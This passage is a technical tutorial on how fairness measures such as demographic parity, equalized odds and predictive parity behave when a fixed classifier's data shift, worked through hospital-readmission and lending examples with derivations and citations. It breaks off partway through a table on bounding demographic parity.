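# Keeping a Fixed Classifier Fair When Its Data Change

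## Fixed classifiers, measures of fairness and changing data

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes after learning from examples whose correct class is known. Lenders use classifiers to decide on loan applications, hospitals to identify patients at high risk, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such decisions can go against one sex, race or age group more often than another, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed numerical measures to detect this. Each measure compares groups within a particular population, so its value can change when the same classifier is used on a different population or a few years later.

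A *fixed classifier* is a trained model whose parameters do not change after deployment, so its user can change only what goes in or what happens to the output. Often the user has no way to alter the model. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, describe a common case in which the user buys the model from a vendor and reaches it through an interface that accepts a person's data and returns a prediction. The user may also be denied the training data for reasons of privacy or intellectual property. Even an owner with full access may be reluctant to retrain the model. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, point out that retraining a large model takes a lot of computing and has to be repeated whenever the data drift or a regulator adds a fairness requirement. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls a fixed model "locked" in its *Digital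 Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* and contrasts it with a continually learning model, whose output for the same inputs may differ before and after an update.

In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, a rural hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The vendor trained and checked the model on patients from several city hospitals, who are the *source domain*. The rural hospital's patients are the *target domain*. The vendor found the model fair to women and men in one particular sense, and the hospital wants to know whether this also holds for its own patients.

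### Measuring fairness from a table of counts

The model takes a patient's record (the inputs, X) and returns a *score* between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance of readmission. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. If the hospital sets the threshold at 0.3, patients who score 0.3 or more get a positive decision, which here means a nurse visits them at home. A higher threshold would mean fewer visits and fewer wasted ones, but it would also miss more patients who would be readmitted. The true label, Y, is positive if the patient is readmitted, and the *sensitive attribute*, A, is sex.

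The counts below are invented. They represent the vendor's check on 2,000 city patients. Staff recorded the scores during the check but did not act on them, because a visit prompted by a score could have prevented a readmission and so changed the patient's label.

| | Flagged, readmitted (true positive) | Flagged, not readmitted (false positive) | Not flagged, readmitted (false negative) | Not flagged, not readmitted (true negative) | Total |
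|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 | 80 | 40 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Men | 320 | 60 | 80 | 540 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these eight numbers.

| Quantity | Women | Men | Criterion that compares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share whose true label is positive | 200/1,000 = 20% | 400/1,000 = 40% | none |
| True positive rate: share flagged among the readmitted | 160/200 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% | equal opportunity: met |
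| False positive rate: share flagged among those not readmitted | 80/800 = 10% | 60/600 = 10% | equalized odds, together with the row above: met |
| Share flagged among all patients | 240/1,000 = 24% | 380/1,000 = 38% | demographic parity: gap of 14 points |
| Positive predictive value: share readmitted among the flagged | 160/240 = 67% | 320/380 = 84% | predictive parity: gap of 17.5 points |

*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever its base rate. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, while *equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. *Predictive parity* requires that positive decisions be correct equally often in every group. The vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its model meets equalized odds even though a flag on a woman's record is wrong about twice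 as often as a flag on a man's (33% against 16%).

That disagreement is not a quirk of the invented numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the identity that ties the quantities together within any one group. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

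For the women this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, as in the table. If the men had the women's predictive value of 67% and kept their true positive rate of 80%, then by the identity their false positive rate would rise to about 27%, and 160 men would be flagged wrongly instead of 60. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal predictive values must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups.

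Chouldechova worked this out while studying COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was right about equally often in both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Chouldechova found both statements true. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with that difference, making high-risk ratings equally reliable in both groups leads to the disparity ProPublica reported.

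Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice is not a statistical one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other and still accept the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. For example, a model that flagged exactly the right patients in the table would flag 20% of women and 40% of men. They motivate equal opportunity with the example that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova regards demographic parity as well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions,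 but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Equalized odds also depends on the labels. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, note that measures which condition on the true label assume that the recorded label is free of bias. That assumption may not hold in a rural district, where a patient who falls ill again but lives two hours from the hospital may never return, and is then recorded as a success.

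Computing any of these measures requires only the decision, the label and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". A hospital can therefore compute them for a model whose inner workings it cannot inspect. However, two models can produce identical tables for quite different reasons, and no oblivious measure can distinguish them.

### How the data change

*Data drift* is change over time in the population a classifier serves. *Domain shift* is a move to another place or population, as when the rural hospital starts using the city model. The same mathematics applies to both, but the difference matters to the user because drift happens gradually and without warning.

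Both can disturb fairness in practice. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) give an example of drift in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They took income classifiers trained on 2014 census data for individual US states, reused them on 2018 data, and showed how accuracy can fall while the demographic parity gap widens. For a change of place, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared radiology models' fairness on data from the training source with their fairness on outside datasets, for 16 combinations of diagnostic task and sensitive attribute. The correlation between the two varied widely. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lung with patients grouped by age, but only weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where models that looked fairer on the source data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

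Checking a classifier's accuracy in the new place does not show whether it is still fair there either. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, a study of intensive-care patients across US hospitals, found that racial gaps in performance varied between hospitals in a different pattern from accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted and observed risk). A hospital that re-validated the model only for accuracy and calibration could therefore miss a change in fairness.

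To be more exact, we have to specify what has changed and what has stayed the same. P(Y | X, A) denotes the chance of each label given a person's inputs and group, and we use the same notation for the other distributions.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but P(Y | X, A) does not. The rural patients are older than the city ones, though a 75-year-old woman with a given record is exactly as likely to be readmitted in either place.
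- *Group-wise prevalence shift*: base rates, P(Y | A), change within groups, but P(X | Y, A) does not. A local infection doubles readmissions among women, while the records of women who come back look just as they did before, and so do the records of women who don't.
- A change in the mix of groups, or *demographic shift*: P(A) changes and nothing changes within any group. The hospital closes its maternity ward and the share of women on its books falls, with the remaining women a fair sample of those it treated before.
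- A change in how labels depend on inputs, or *concept shift*: P(Y | X, A) itself changes. A new heart drug comes into use, and patients with the same records as last year's now return half as often.

Published definitions differ, so it helps to check which one a theorem uses before relying on it. Group-wise prevalence shift corresponds to what Asiaee and Aryan (2026) call "group-conditional prior probability shift" in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They distinguish it from classical *label shift*, in which the distribution of inputs given the label alone stays the same and only the overall base rate changes; their version lets women's and men's base rates change by different amounts. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines covariate shift as any change in the distribution of inputs, whereas Barrainkua and colleagues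 and Chen and colleagues also require P(Y | X, A) to stay the same. The survey also defines "dependence shift", a change in the association between label and sensitive attribute, which overlaps with group-wise prevalence shift but places no condition on the inputs.

The categories also overlap. Suppose the women's base rate rises from 20% to 40% in a pure group-wise prevalence shift. The odds of readmission go from 1:4 to 2:3, and by Bayes' rule the odds for every individual woman rise by the same factor, 8/3. A woman whose record used to imply a 50% chance of return now has about a 73% chance. So P(Y | X, A) has changed, and an analyst who looked only at that quantity would report a concept shift. The distribution of women's records has also changed, since more of them now resemble those of people who return, and an analyst with no labels might report a covariate shift. The cases differ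 in which distribution is assumed to have stayed the same, and that assumption determines which fairness measures still hold. Usually it is only roughly true. Barrainkua and colleagues think most shifts in real settings combine several kinds.

Sometimes the question has no answer. If the city hospitals treated nobody over 90 and the rural one does, the source domain has no value of P(Y | X, A) for those patients to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined and cannot be estimated when source and target inputs do not overlap in this way, and proposes a replacement.

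### Where a correction can act

Barrainkua and colleagues sort fairness methods by when they intervene. In *preprocessing*, the developer changes the data before training. Early methods switched some people's labels or gave some people more weight, and newer ones learn a new representation of everyone's inputs. In *in-processing*, the developer adds a term to the training objective that penalises unfairness, or imposes fairness as a constraint. In *post-processing*, the user can adjust the scores, thresholds or decisions after training.

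A fixed classifier rules out the middle option, and it matters which of two kinds of preprocessing is meant. The ordinary kind produces a cleaned dataset for training a new classifier. Suppose a developer rescales the number of earlier admissions so that women and men have the same distribution of values. A model trained on the rescaled numbers will fit its weights to them. But the model the hospital bought was trained on the original numbers and will still give a "3" its old weight, with results nobody has checked. Huang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for not controlling how the altered data relate to the inputs the classifier was built for, which means the classifier may stop working well unless somebody retrains it.

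The other kind fits the transformation to one classifier. It runs altered inputs through the fixed model and adjusts the alteration until the groups' results are close enough and the predictions are still good enough. The resulting *preprocessor* alters inputs before they reach the classifier, but it is fitted after the classifier has been trained. Wang and colleagues build one that changes only the disadvantaged group's inputs. Their method needs neither the training data nor a new model, but it does need an audit sample from the new population, with known outcomes. Huang and colleagues train theirs through the classifier, which must therefore return gradients (how its loss would respond to small changes in each input) as well as predictions. Their method can't be trained through an interface that returns only predictions. "Black box" in this literature can mean either level of access, so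 a buyer should ask which one a method requires.

### What "guarantee" can mean

Papers and vendors use the term "fairness guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A definition from Chen and colleagues helps in interpreting these claims. A decision rule is ε-fair *on a distribution* if its disparity on that distribution is at most ε. Because ε-fairness is always relative to a distribution, a claim that doesn't specify one is incomplete.

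The weakest claim is a gap measured once on a sample. The vendor's table is an example. Its sample came from city patients in the year of the test, and even for that population the gap is an estimate. The vendor calculated the equal true positive rates from only 200 women and 400 men who were readmitted, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either side of zero.

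A method may instead penalise unfairness in training. Huang and colleagues fit their preprocessor by minimising λ times the classification loss plus (1 − λ) times a fairness loss, with λ between 0 and 1, and describe the result as providing fairness guarantees. The penalty discourages a gap but sets no upper limit on its size. If closing the gap would reduce accuracy too much at the chosen λ, the optimiser leaves some of it open, and the remaining gap has to be measured on fresh data. Fairness here is relative to the distribution of the data used for fitting.

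A proved bound limits how large the disparity can be, provided its premises hold. In one form given by Chen and colleagues, the disparity on the target is at most the disparity on the source plus L × B, where B limits how far each group's distribution may have moved and L limits how fast disparity can grow with that movement. The bound holds for every target distribution within these limits, but the user has to supply B, and the bound does not cover the rural patients if they differ by more than B.

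Other bounds hold with a stated probability. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses a dataset to produce a new representation of the inputs that is ε-fair with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee applies to the population the dataset came from, and extending it to another population requires a further argument. When there is little data and ε and δ are strict, there may be no useful algorithm that can meet the requirement, and this one is then allowed to return no solution.

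## Working out which fairness guarantees survive a shift

A fixed classifier gives the same decision for the same record wherever it runs. If its results for a group change, either the group's records or their labels have changed. We can therefore work out in advance which fairness measures a given shift can disturb.

In the hospital example, the share of women that the model flags depends only on their records, so it can change only if P(X | A) changes. The true positive rate depends on the records of the women who return, P(X | Y = 1, A), and the false positive rate on the records of those who do not. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, turn this into conditions for fairness to carry over from source to target. Demographic parity carries over if P(X | A) stays the same, equalized odds if P(X | Y, A) does, and equal opportunity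 if P(X | Y = 1, A) does. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use the same conditions for demographic parity and equalized odds. Even when a condition fails, the gap between two groups can stay the same if their rates happen to change by the same amount.

*Precision*, also called positive predictive value, depends on which people the classifier accepts and how likely each of them is to be positive.

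### When base rates change within groups

In a group-wise prevalence shift, P(X | Y, A) stays the same, so the model flags the same share of the women who return as before, and the same share of those who do not. Asiaee and Aryan prove that true and false positive rates therefore stay the same in every group, for any score and any threshold, even if each group has its own threshold. If equalized odds or equal opportunity held before the shift, it still holds exactly. Any existing violation also persists, so a classifier that missed women at a higher rate than men will still do so by the same margin.

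The acceptance rate, meaning the share of a group that gets a positive decision, is an average of the two error-related rates weighted by the base rate p:

acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

When a group's base rate rises by one percentage point, its acceptance rate rises by TPR − FPR percentage points. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2 in each of two groups, and both groups start with a base rate of 0.3. It accepts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 of each group. It meets equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity all at once, which Chouldechova's identity allows because the base rates are equal. Then the second group's base rate rises to 0.5.

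| | First group, before and after | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity is now off by 12 percentage points and predictive parity by 17. Someone monitoring only accuracy would miss these changes because the numbers chosen here leave it unchanged. Accuracy within a group is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), and as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains, this stays constant as p varies only when TPR equals 1 − FPR. Here both are 0.8. For the vendor's model they are 0.8 and 0.9, so doubling the women's base rate from 20% to 40% would lower accuracy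 among women from 88% to 86%.

The same doubling would close the vendor's parity gap. The model flagged 24% of women and 38% of men. At the new base rate it would flag 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of women, so the 14-point gap would disappear, along with the gap in predictive value. Both gaps would close because women and men would return at the same rate, not because the model had become fairer. For any classifier that meets equalized odds, the demographic parity gap is TPR − FPR multiplied by the difference in base rates, so it grows and shrinks with that difference.

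### Demographic parity under two sets of base rates

Asiaee and Aryan also prove a stronger result: a classifier that carries any information about the label cannot keep demographic parity when base rates change, unless the changes happen to satisfy one equation. The proof is short. Write D₁ and D₂ for TPR − FPR in the two groups. Parity under the old base rates p₁ and p₂ means

FPR₁ + p₁D₁ = FPR₂ + p₂D₂.

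Parity under the new base rates q₁ and q₂ means

FPR₁ + q₁D₁ = FPR₂ + q₂D₂.

The false positive rates and the D's are the same in both lines, because the shift does not affect them. Subtracting the old line from the new one leaves

(q₁ − p₁)D₁ = (q₂ − p₂)D₂.

If D₁ and D₂ are both zero, the equation holds however the base rates change, but the classifier is useless because it accepts positives and negatives equally often. If neither is zero, the two changes must have one exact ratio, and there is no reason to expect an epidemic or a recession to produce it. The paper gives the condition as a ratio of changes, which is undefined if one group's base rate doesn't change. The product form above also covers that case. If only the second group's base rate changes, the left side is zero, so parity fails unless D₂ is zero.

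Demographic parity can drift even when the groups' base rates change by the same proportion, contrary to a remark in the paper. For example, a classifier might have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in one group, whose base rate is 0.30, and a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in the other, whose base rate is 0.35. It accepts 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.38 of the first group and 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.38 of the second, so parity holds. If both base rates double, the acceptance rates become 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.56 and 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.66, a gap of 0.10.

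According to the equation, doubling the base rates breaks parity because it raises the acceptance rate by 0.18 in the first group, whose base rate rises by 0.30, and by 0.28 in the second, whose base rate rises by 0.35. Parity would have held if the second group's base rate had risen by only 0.225, to 0.575. Equal proportional changes preserve parity only if the two groups also have the same false positive rate. A user who knows only that an illness has become more common by the same percentage among women and men therefore can't conclude that parity still holds.

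Predictive parity has a similar condition, which is easiest to see in odds. Chouldechova's identity can be rearranged as

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

The last factor does not change in a group-wise prevalence shift, so the odds that a positive decision is right change in proportion to the base-rate odds. If predictive parity held before the shift, it holds afterwards only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups. This condition applies even when the groups have equal TPR/FPR. In the worked example, TPR/FPR is 4 in both groups, but precision goes from equal to 0.63 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Asiaee and Aryan describe the condition only as a nonlinear constraint, and they wrongly treat groups with equal TPR/FPR as exempt from it.

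### How far the evidence for this goes

Asiaee and Aryan checked their formulas on synthetic data with two input variables. They drew the positives and negatives of each group from fixed bell-shaped distributions and varied only the proportion of positives, or base rate. In the target data, the base rates ranged from 0.1 in one group and 0.7 in the other to the reverse. The equalized-odds gap, which they define as the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates, stayed at about 0.03. The demographic parity gap went from near zero where base rates matched to above 0.2 at the largest shift, close to what the formula predicts from rates measured on source data. The result confirms the algebra and suggests that a user who knows the new base rates can forecast the drift. The experiment does not measure how often real shifts are of this kind, because the data were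 generated to meet the assumption.

They also ran a test on Adult, a dataset of American census records with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. They built the assumption into the test by resampling people within each combination of sex and income. The unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 0.216 with target base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, and still had a gap of 0.149 with base rates of 0.20 and 0.25. If true and false positive rates had been the same for women and men, base rates five points apart could have produced a gap of at most 0.05. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from differences in those rates, and bringing the base rates closer together will not remove it. The paper's remedy is to reset the decision thresholds for the new base rates.

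Doctors have long made the same assumption about medical tests. They describe a test by its sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), and expect both to hold from one clinic to the next. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as stable for practical purposes, but adds that features of the study or the population can make them vary with prevalence. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which deals with tuberculosis, recommends evaluating sensitivity and specificity as a function of prevalence and other local conditions.

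The infection at the rural hospital shows how the assumption can fail. The assumption holds if the extra women who return have records like those of the women who returned before. But a model trained on city patients may have learned to recognise heart failure and not infection. Suppose 200 women in 1,000 would have returned anyway and the infection brings back another 200. If the model flags 80% of the first 200 but only 40% of the infected women, the true positive rate among women falls to 60%, while it stays at 80% among men. The model now violates equal opportunity by 20 percentage points, although a report on the outbreak might contain only the higher readmission rate.

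Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, restate the result for a fixed model and suggest how such shifts could happen. A new contraceptive pill might change how common a disease is among women but not among men, or doctors might adopt diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. The second example is doubtful because new criteria change who counts as positive, and if they bring in milder cases, the typical record of a positive patient changes too. A clearer example in the same paper is a researcher who deliberately over- or undersamples positives in a dataset. This changes the base rates but not the records within each class, so a demographic parity gap measured on the rebalanced dataset may not match the gap in the original population.

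Parikh and colleagues focus mainly on models trained so that their internal representation of a person has the same distribution in every group. Such a model satisfies demographic parity on the population where the representations match. The match does not generally survive a change in base rates, so parity is no longer guaranteed. If the developer instead aligns the representations separately among positives and among negatives, both the alignment and equalized odds survive the change.

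### When the inputs change

Covariate shift reverses the pattern. Suppose a lender's classifier has one input, whether a person has a steady job (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and accepts everyone with x = 1. In both groups, 80% of people with a steady job would repay a loan, compared with 20% of people without a steady job. At first, half of each group has a steady job. Then a factory closes, and the share in one group falls to 20%.

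| Group affected by the closure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share with x = 1, which is also the acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose the group has 1,000 people. Before the closure, 500 had steady jobs, and 400 of them would repay, as would 100 of the other 500. The lender accepts people with steady jobs, so it accepted 400 of the 500 who would repay, a true positive rate of 0.80. After the closure, 200 have steady jobs, and 160 of them would repay, as would 160 of the other 800. The lender now accepts 160 of the 320 who would repay, a rate of 0.50. The other group has not changed, so the two groups now differ by 0.30 in both true positive rate and acceptance rate. Predictive parity still holds exactly, because 80% of the people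 accepted in each group would repay.

Precision stays the same here only because everyone the classifier accepts is equally likely to repay. Covariate shift preserves P(Y | X, A), the chance of each label given the inputs, but precision is the average chance of repayment among the people accepted. Suppose half of them have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.6 chance, which makes precision 0.75. If the shift leaves only one in five with a 0.9 chance, precision falls to 0.66, although no kind of applicant has become riskier. If this happens in only one group, predictive parity fails too.

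Accuracy is also an average, taken over everyone in the group. Schrouff and colleagues say that classification error carries over when labels depend on inputs as before, but they mean the error for people with given inputs. A group's overall error rises if hard cases become more common. Singh and colleagues calculate the overall error in the target by reweighting the source errors according to how much more or less common each kind of record is there. In the lending example, the classifier is right 80% of the time both for people with steady jobs and for people without them, so changing their proportions doesn't affect its accuracy.

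A shift that changes a group can almost never preserve both the error rates and the meaning of each record. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in the group with record x is positive equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by P(x | Y = 1)/P(x | Y = 0). Group-wise prevalence shift holds that last ratio fixed, and covariate shift holds the odds for each record fixed. If both are fixed, the base rate is fixed too, and nothing in the group has changed. The only exception is a label that the record determines with certainty. Otherwise, once a group has changed, a user can rely on at most one of the two assumptions. If neither holds, the user must rely on limits on the size of the change, as in the bounds of Chen and colleagues.

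### When the mix of groups changes

If only the proportions of women and men change, every quantity computed within a group stays the same, and so does every gap between groups. Equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity therefore still hold if they held before the shift.

Figures for the whole population do change with the group shares. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the overall acceptance rate changes linearly with those shares, with a slope equal to the demographic parity gap. In their example, a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate can be anywhere between 40% and 80%. The vendor's model flags 31% of all patients when half are women. If the hospital closes its maternity ward and the share of women falls to a quarter, the model will flag 34.5% and the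 hospital will need more nurses. A classifier with no parity gap would flag the same share of patients whatever the mix, and Taturyan and colleagues propose defining demographic parity by this stability.

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues define a gap by comparing each group's error rates with those of the whole population, rather than with the other group's. A gap defined this way changes with the mix of groups even if both groups' rates stay fixed, because the population rate moves towards that of the group whose share grows.

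*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) warns that earlier fairness assurances are often invalid once some subgroups become more or less common. This need not contradict the result above, because the subgroups that change in size may not be the groups the user compares. In reality, closing a maternity ward removes mostly young women. Suppose that before the closure a third of the women were over 65, and the model flagged 52% of them and 10% of the younger women, or 24% overall. If half of the remaining women are over 65, the model flags 31% of women, and the parity gap with men falls from 14 points to 7, although nothing has changed within either age band. This is a change in group mix when the user compares age bands, so every gap carries over, but it is a covariate shift when the user compares women with men.

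### When labels depend on inputs in a new way

When P(Y | X, A) changes, no measure that uses the label is guaranteed to stay the same, because the definition of this shift doesn't limit which records have a different label probability or how different it is. In the vendor's table, the model flagged 380 of 1,000 men, 320 of whom returned, and missed another 80 who returned. Suppose a new heart drug halves returns among the flagged men, who are mostly heart patients, and has no effect on anyone else. Then 160 flagged men and 80 unflagged men return. The true positive rate among men falls from 80% to 67%, precision falls from 84% to 42%, and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 29%. The women's figures don't change, so equalized odds no longer holds. Predictive parity still fails, but precision is now higher for women instead of men.

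Demographic parity is the only measure that can survive the shift. The men's records are the same as before, so the model still flags 38% of them, and under Singh and colleagues' condition the parity gap is still 14 points. A hospital that tracks only the share of patients flagged would therefore see no change, even though more than half of the visits to flagged men went to men who would not have returned. If the records also change, demographic parity is no longer guaranteed either.

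### The measures against the shifts

The table applies when the classifier and its thresholds stay fixed and each shift occurs alone. "Holds" means that the shift leaves any existing gap unchanged.

| | Change in group mix only | Group-wise prevalence shift | Covariate shift within a group | Change in how labels depend on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Holds | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
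| Equal opportunity | Holds | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Holds | Fails for an informative classifier, unless (q₁ − p₁)D₁ = (q₂ − p₂)D₂ | Can fail | Holds if each group's inputs stay the same |
| Predictive parity | Holds | Fails unless base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups | Holds if the accepted people keep the same mix of risks | Can fail |
| Accuracy within a group | Holds | Changes unless TPR = 1 − FPR | Holds if the classifier is equally accurate for all inputs | Can change |
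| Chance of a positive label for a given record | Holds | Odds change by one factor throughout the group | Holds | Changes by definition |

### Finding out which shift has occurred

Unlabelled records from the target can be used to check whether P(X | A) has changed. If it has not, demographic parity is preserved. Singh and colleagues point out that the other conditions cannot be tested without labelled target data.

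Suppose the lender in the example sees the share of people with steady jobs in one group fall from 0.50 to 0.38 and does not yet know who repays. If this is a covariate shift, the base rate has fallen to 0.43 and the true positive rate has dropped from 0.80 to 0.71, while precision is still 0.80. But a prevalence shift that lowered the base rate to 0.30 would also produce a share of 0.38, and then the true positive rate would still be 0.80 and precision would have dropped to 0.63. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data equally well, but equalized odds survives only under the second. With repayment records for about 50 accepted people, the lender would have an 80% chance of telling a precision of 0.80 from one of 0.63 at the usual 5% significance level.

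With labels, an analyst can compare outcomes for people with the same score before and after the shift. Suppose the vendor's scores were accurate for women in the city, so that, for example, 10% of women who scored 0.1 returned. In a covariate shift, the return rate at each score should stay roughly the same. If a prevalence shift has instead doubled the women's base rate, the odds of returning at every score rise by the factor of 8/3 found earlier, so women who scored 0.1 and 0.3 should now return 23% and 53% of the time. Any other pattern, such as a rise at high scores only, suggests that labels depend on inputs in a new way. The comparison is imperfect because people with the same score can have different records and different risks. Comparing the scores of positives in source and target, and likewise the scores of negatives, is a more direct way to check whether equalized odds has survived.

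Labels collected after the model goes into use also reflect the nurses' visits, so the hospital could mistake the effect of those visits for a change in the population.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer formal tests for changes in the inputs, in the labels, in the inputs given the label and in the labels given the inputs. They measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases, on the principle that it cannot do so if the distributions are the same. The total divergence splits in two ways:

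total = inputs + labels given inputs = labels + inputs given labels.

An analyst can estimate the conditional terms by subtraction and compare their sizes. In a pure covariate shift, the term for labels given inputs is zero, and in a pure prevalence shift, the term for inputs given labels is zero.

Maia Polo and colleagues test whether the term for inputs given labels differs from zero by more than chance. They shuffle the source and target tags among cases with the same label and recompute the term many times. To test the term for labels given inputs, they fit a model of the labels and draw artificial target labels from it, so the rate of false alarms depends on how good that model is. The test on inputs alone is the only one that works without target labels. None of the tests distinguishes between groups, so the hospital would have to run them on women and men separately, with less data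 for each.

Knowledge of how the data arise is also evidence about the type of shift. Schrouff and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the label causes the inputs from tasks in which the inputs cause the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so if it becomes more common and its symptoms stay the same, a diagnostic model faces a prevalence shift. In many predictions of future risk, the inputs cause the label. Smoking contributes to later heart attacks, and if more people in one group take up smoking, a covariate shift is the more natural assumption. Asiaee and Aryan suggest diagnosis, credit risk and reoffending as settings for their result, but in the last two, as in readmission, the inputs largely precede the outcome. A user in such a setting should want direct evidence that P(X | Y, A) has stayed the same before relying on the equalized-odds result.

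Schrouff and colleagues use a causal diagram to design their tests. For each variable, they test whether its distribution, given its direct causes, differs between source and target. Before comparing, they reweight both samples so that the direct causes have the same distribution in each. They applied these tests to two medical models whose fairness had not transferred from source to target.

A model trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service identified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about 1 percentage point on American data and by almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency from the American data, and the images differed even after the researchers accounted for diagnosis, age and sex.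 Every component of the data had shifted, so none of the conditions under which fairness carries over held.

The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers built it on data from general units at a Boston hospital and tried it in the same hospital's cardiac units, where the accuracy gap between women and men grew from 1 point to 2.7. The patients in the cardiac units differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatment. After accounting for these differences, the researchers found no significant change in laboratory results, vital signs or the chance of a long stay. This looks like a covariate shift, though Schrouff and colleagues caution that their tests are better at revealing problems than at certifying that nothing has changed. A real change can easily go undetected in a small sample.

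They then adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units, and reduced the gap there to about 0.00001. The same adjustment increased the gap in the cardiac units from 0.05 to 0.16.

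## Bounding the loss of fairness before deployment

The researchers in Boston could tell that their adjustment had backfired because they already had data from the cardiac units. A vendor about to freeze a model usually has no data from the places that will buy it. It can guarantee a bound on the fairness gap in those places only by assuming a limit on how much their populations differ from the source population. The bound is the largest gap that any population within that limit could produce.

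Chen and colleagues' bounds require the user to choose a measure of distance and a limit on how far each group's data may shift, but not to model why borrowers or patients change. The largest fairness gap within those limits is usually hard to compute, so they derive simpler formulas that can overstate it but not understate it. Each formula applies to one fairness measure and one kind of shift.

### Demographic parity when a group's records change

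For a record x in one group, let w(x) be its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, so that a record which becomes twice as common has w = 2. Let V be the variance of w over the source, and r the group's acceptance rate there. For two groups, the bound is

target gap ≤ source gap + √(r₁(1 − r₁)V₁) + √(r₂(1 − r₂)V₂).

The bound follows from writing a group's acceptance rate in the target as the source average of w(x) times the decision (1 or 0). Since w averages 1, the change in the rate equals the covariance between w and the decision. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are √V and √(r(1 − r)). The gap cannot grow by more than the sum of the two groups' changes. Chen and colleagues state the result for covariate shift, but the argument doesn't use labels, so it also holds if the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

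How tight the bound is depends on which records change. The first two rows below use shifts from the previous section, the factory closure and the maternity ward closure that leaves the hospital with older women. The second and third rows use the same model, which flags 52% of women over 65 and 10% of younger women, but in the third row the source data include hardly any older women.

| Change in one group | V | Actual change in acceptance rate | Largest change under the bound | Share of the group that has to be replaced |
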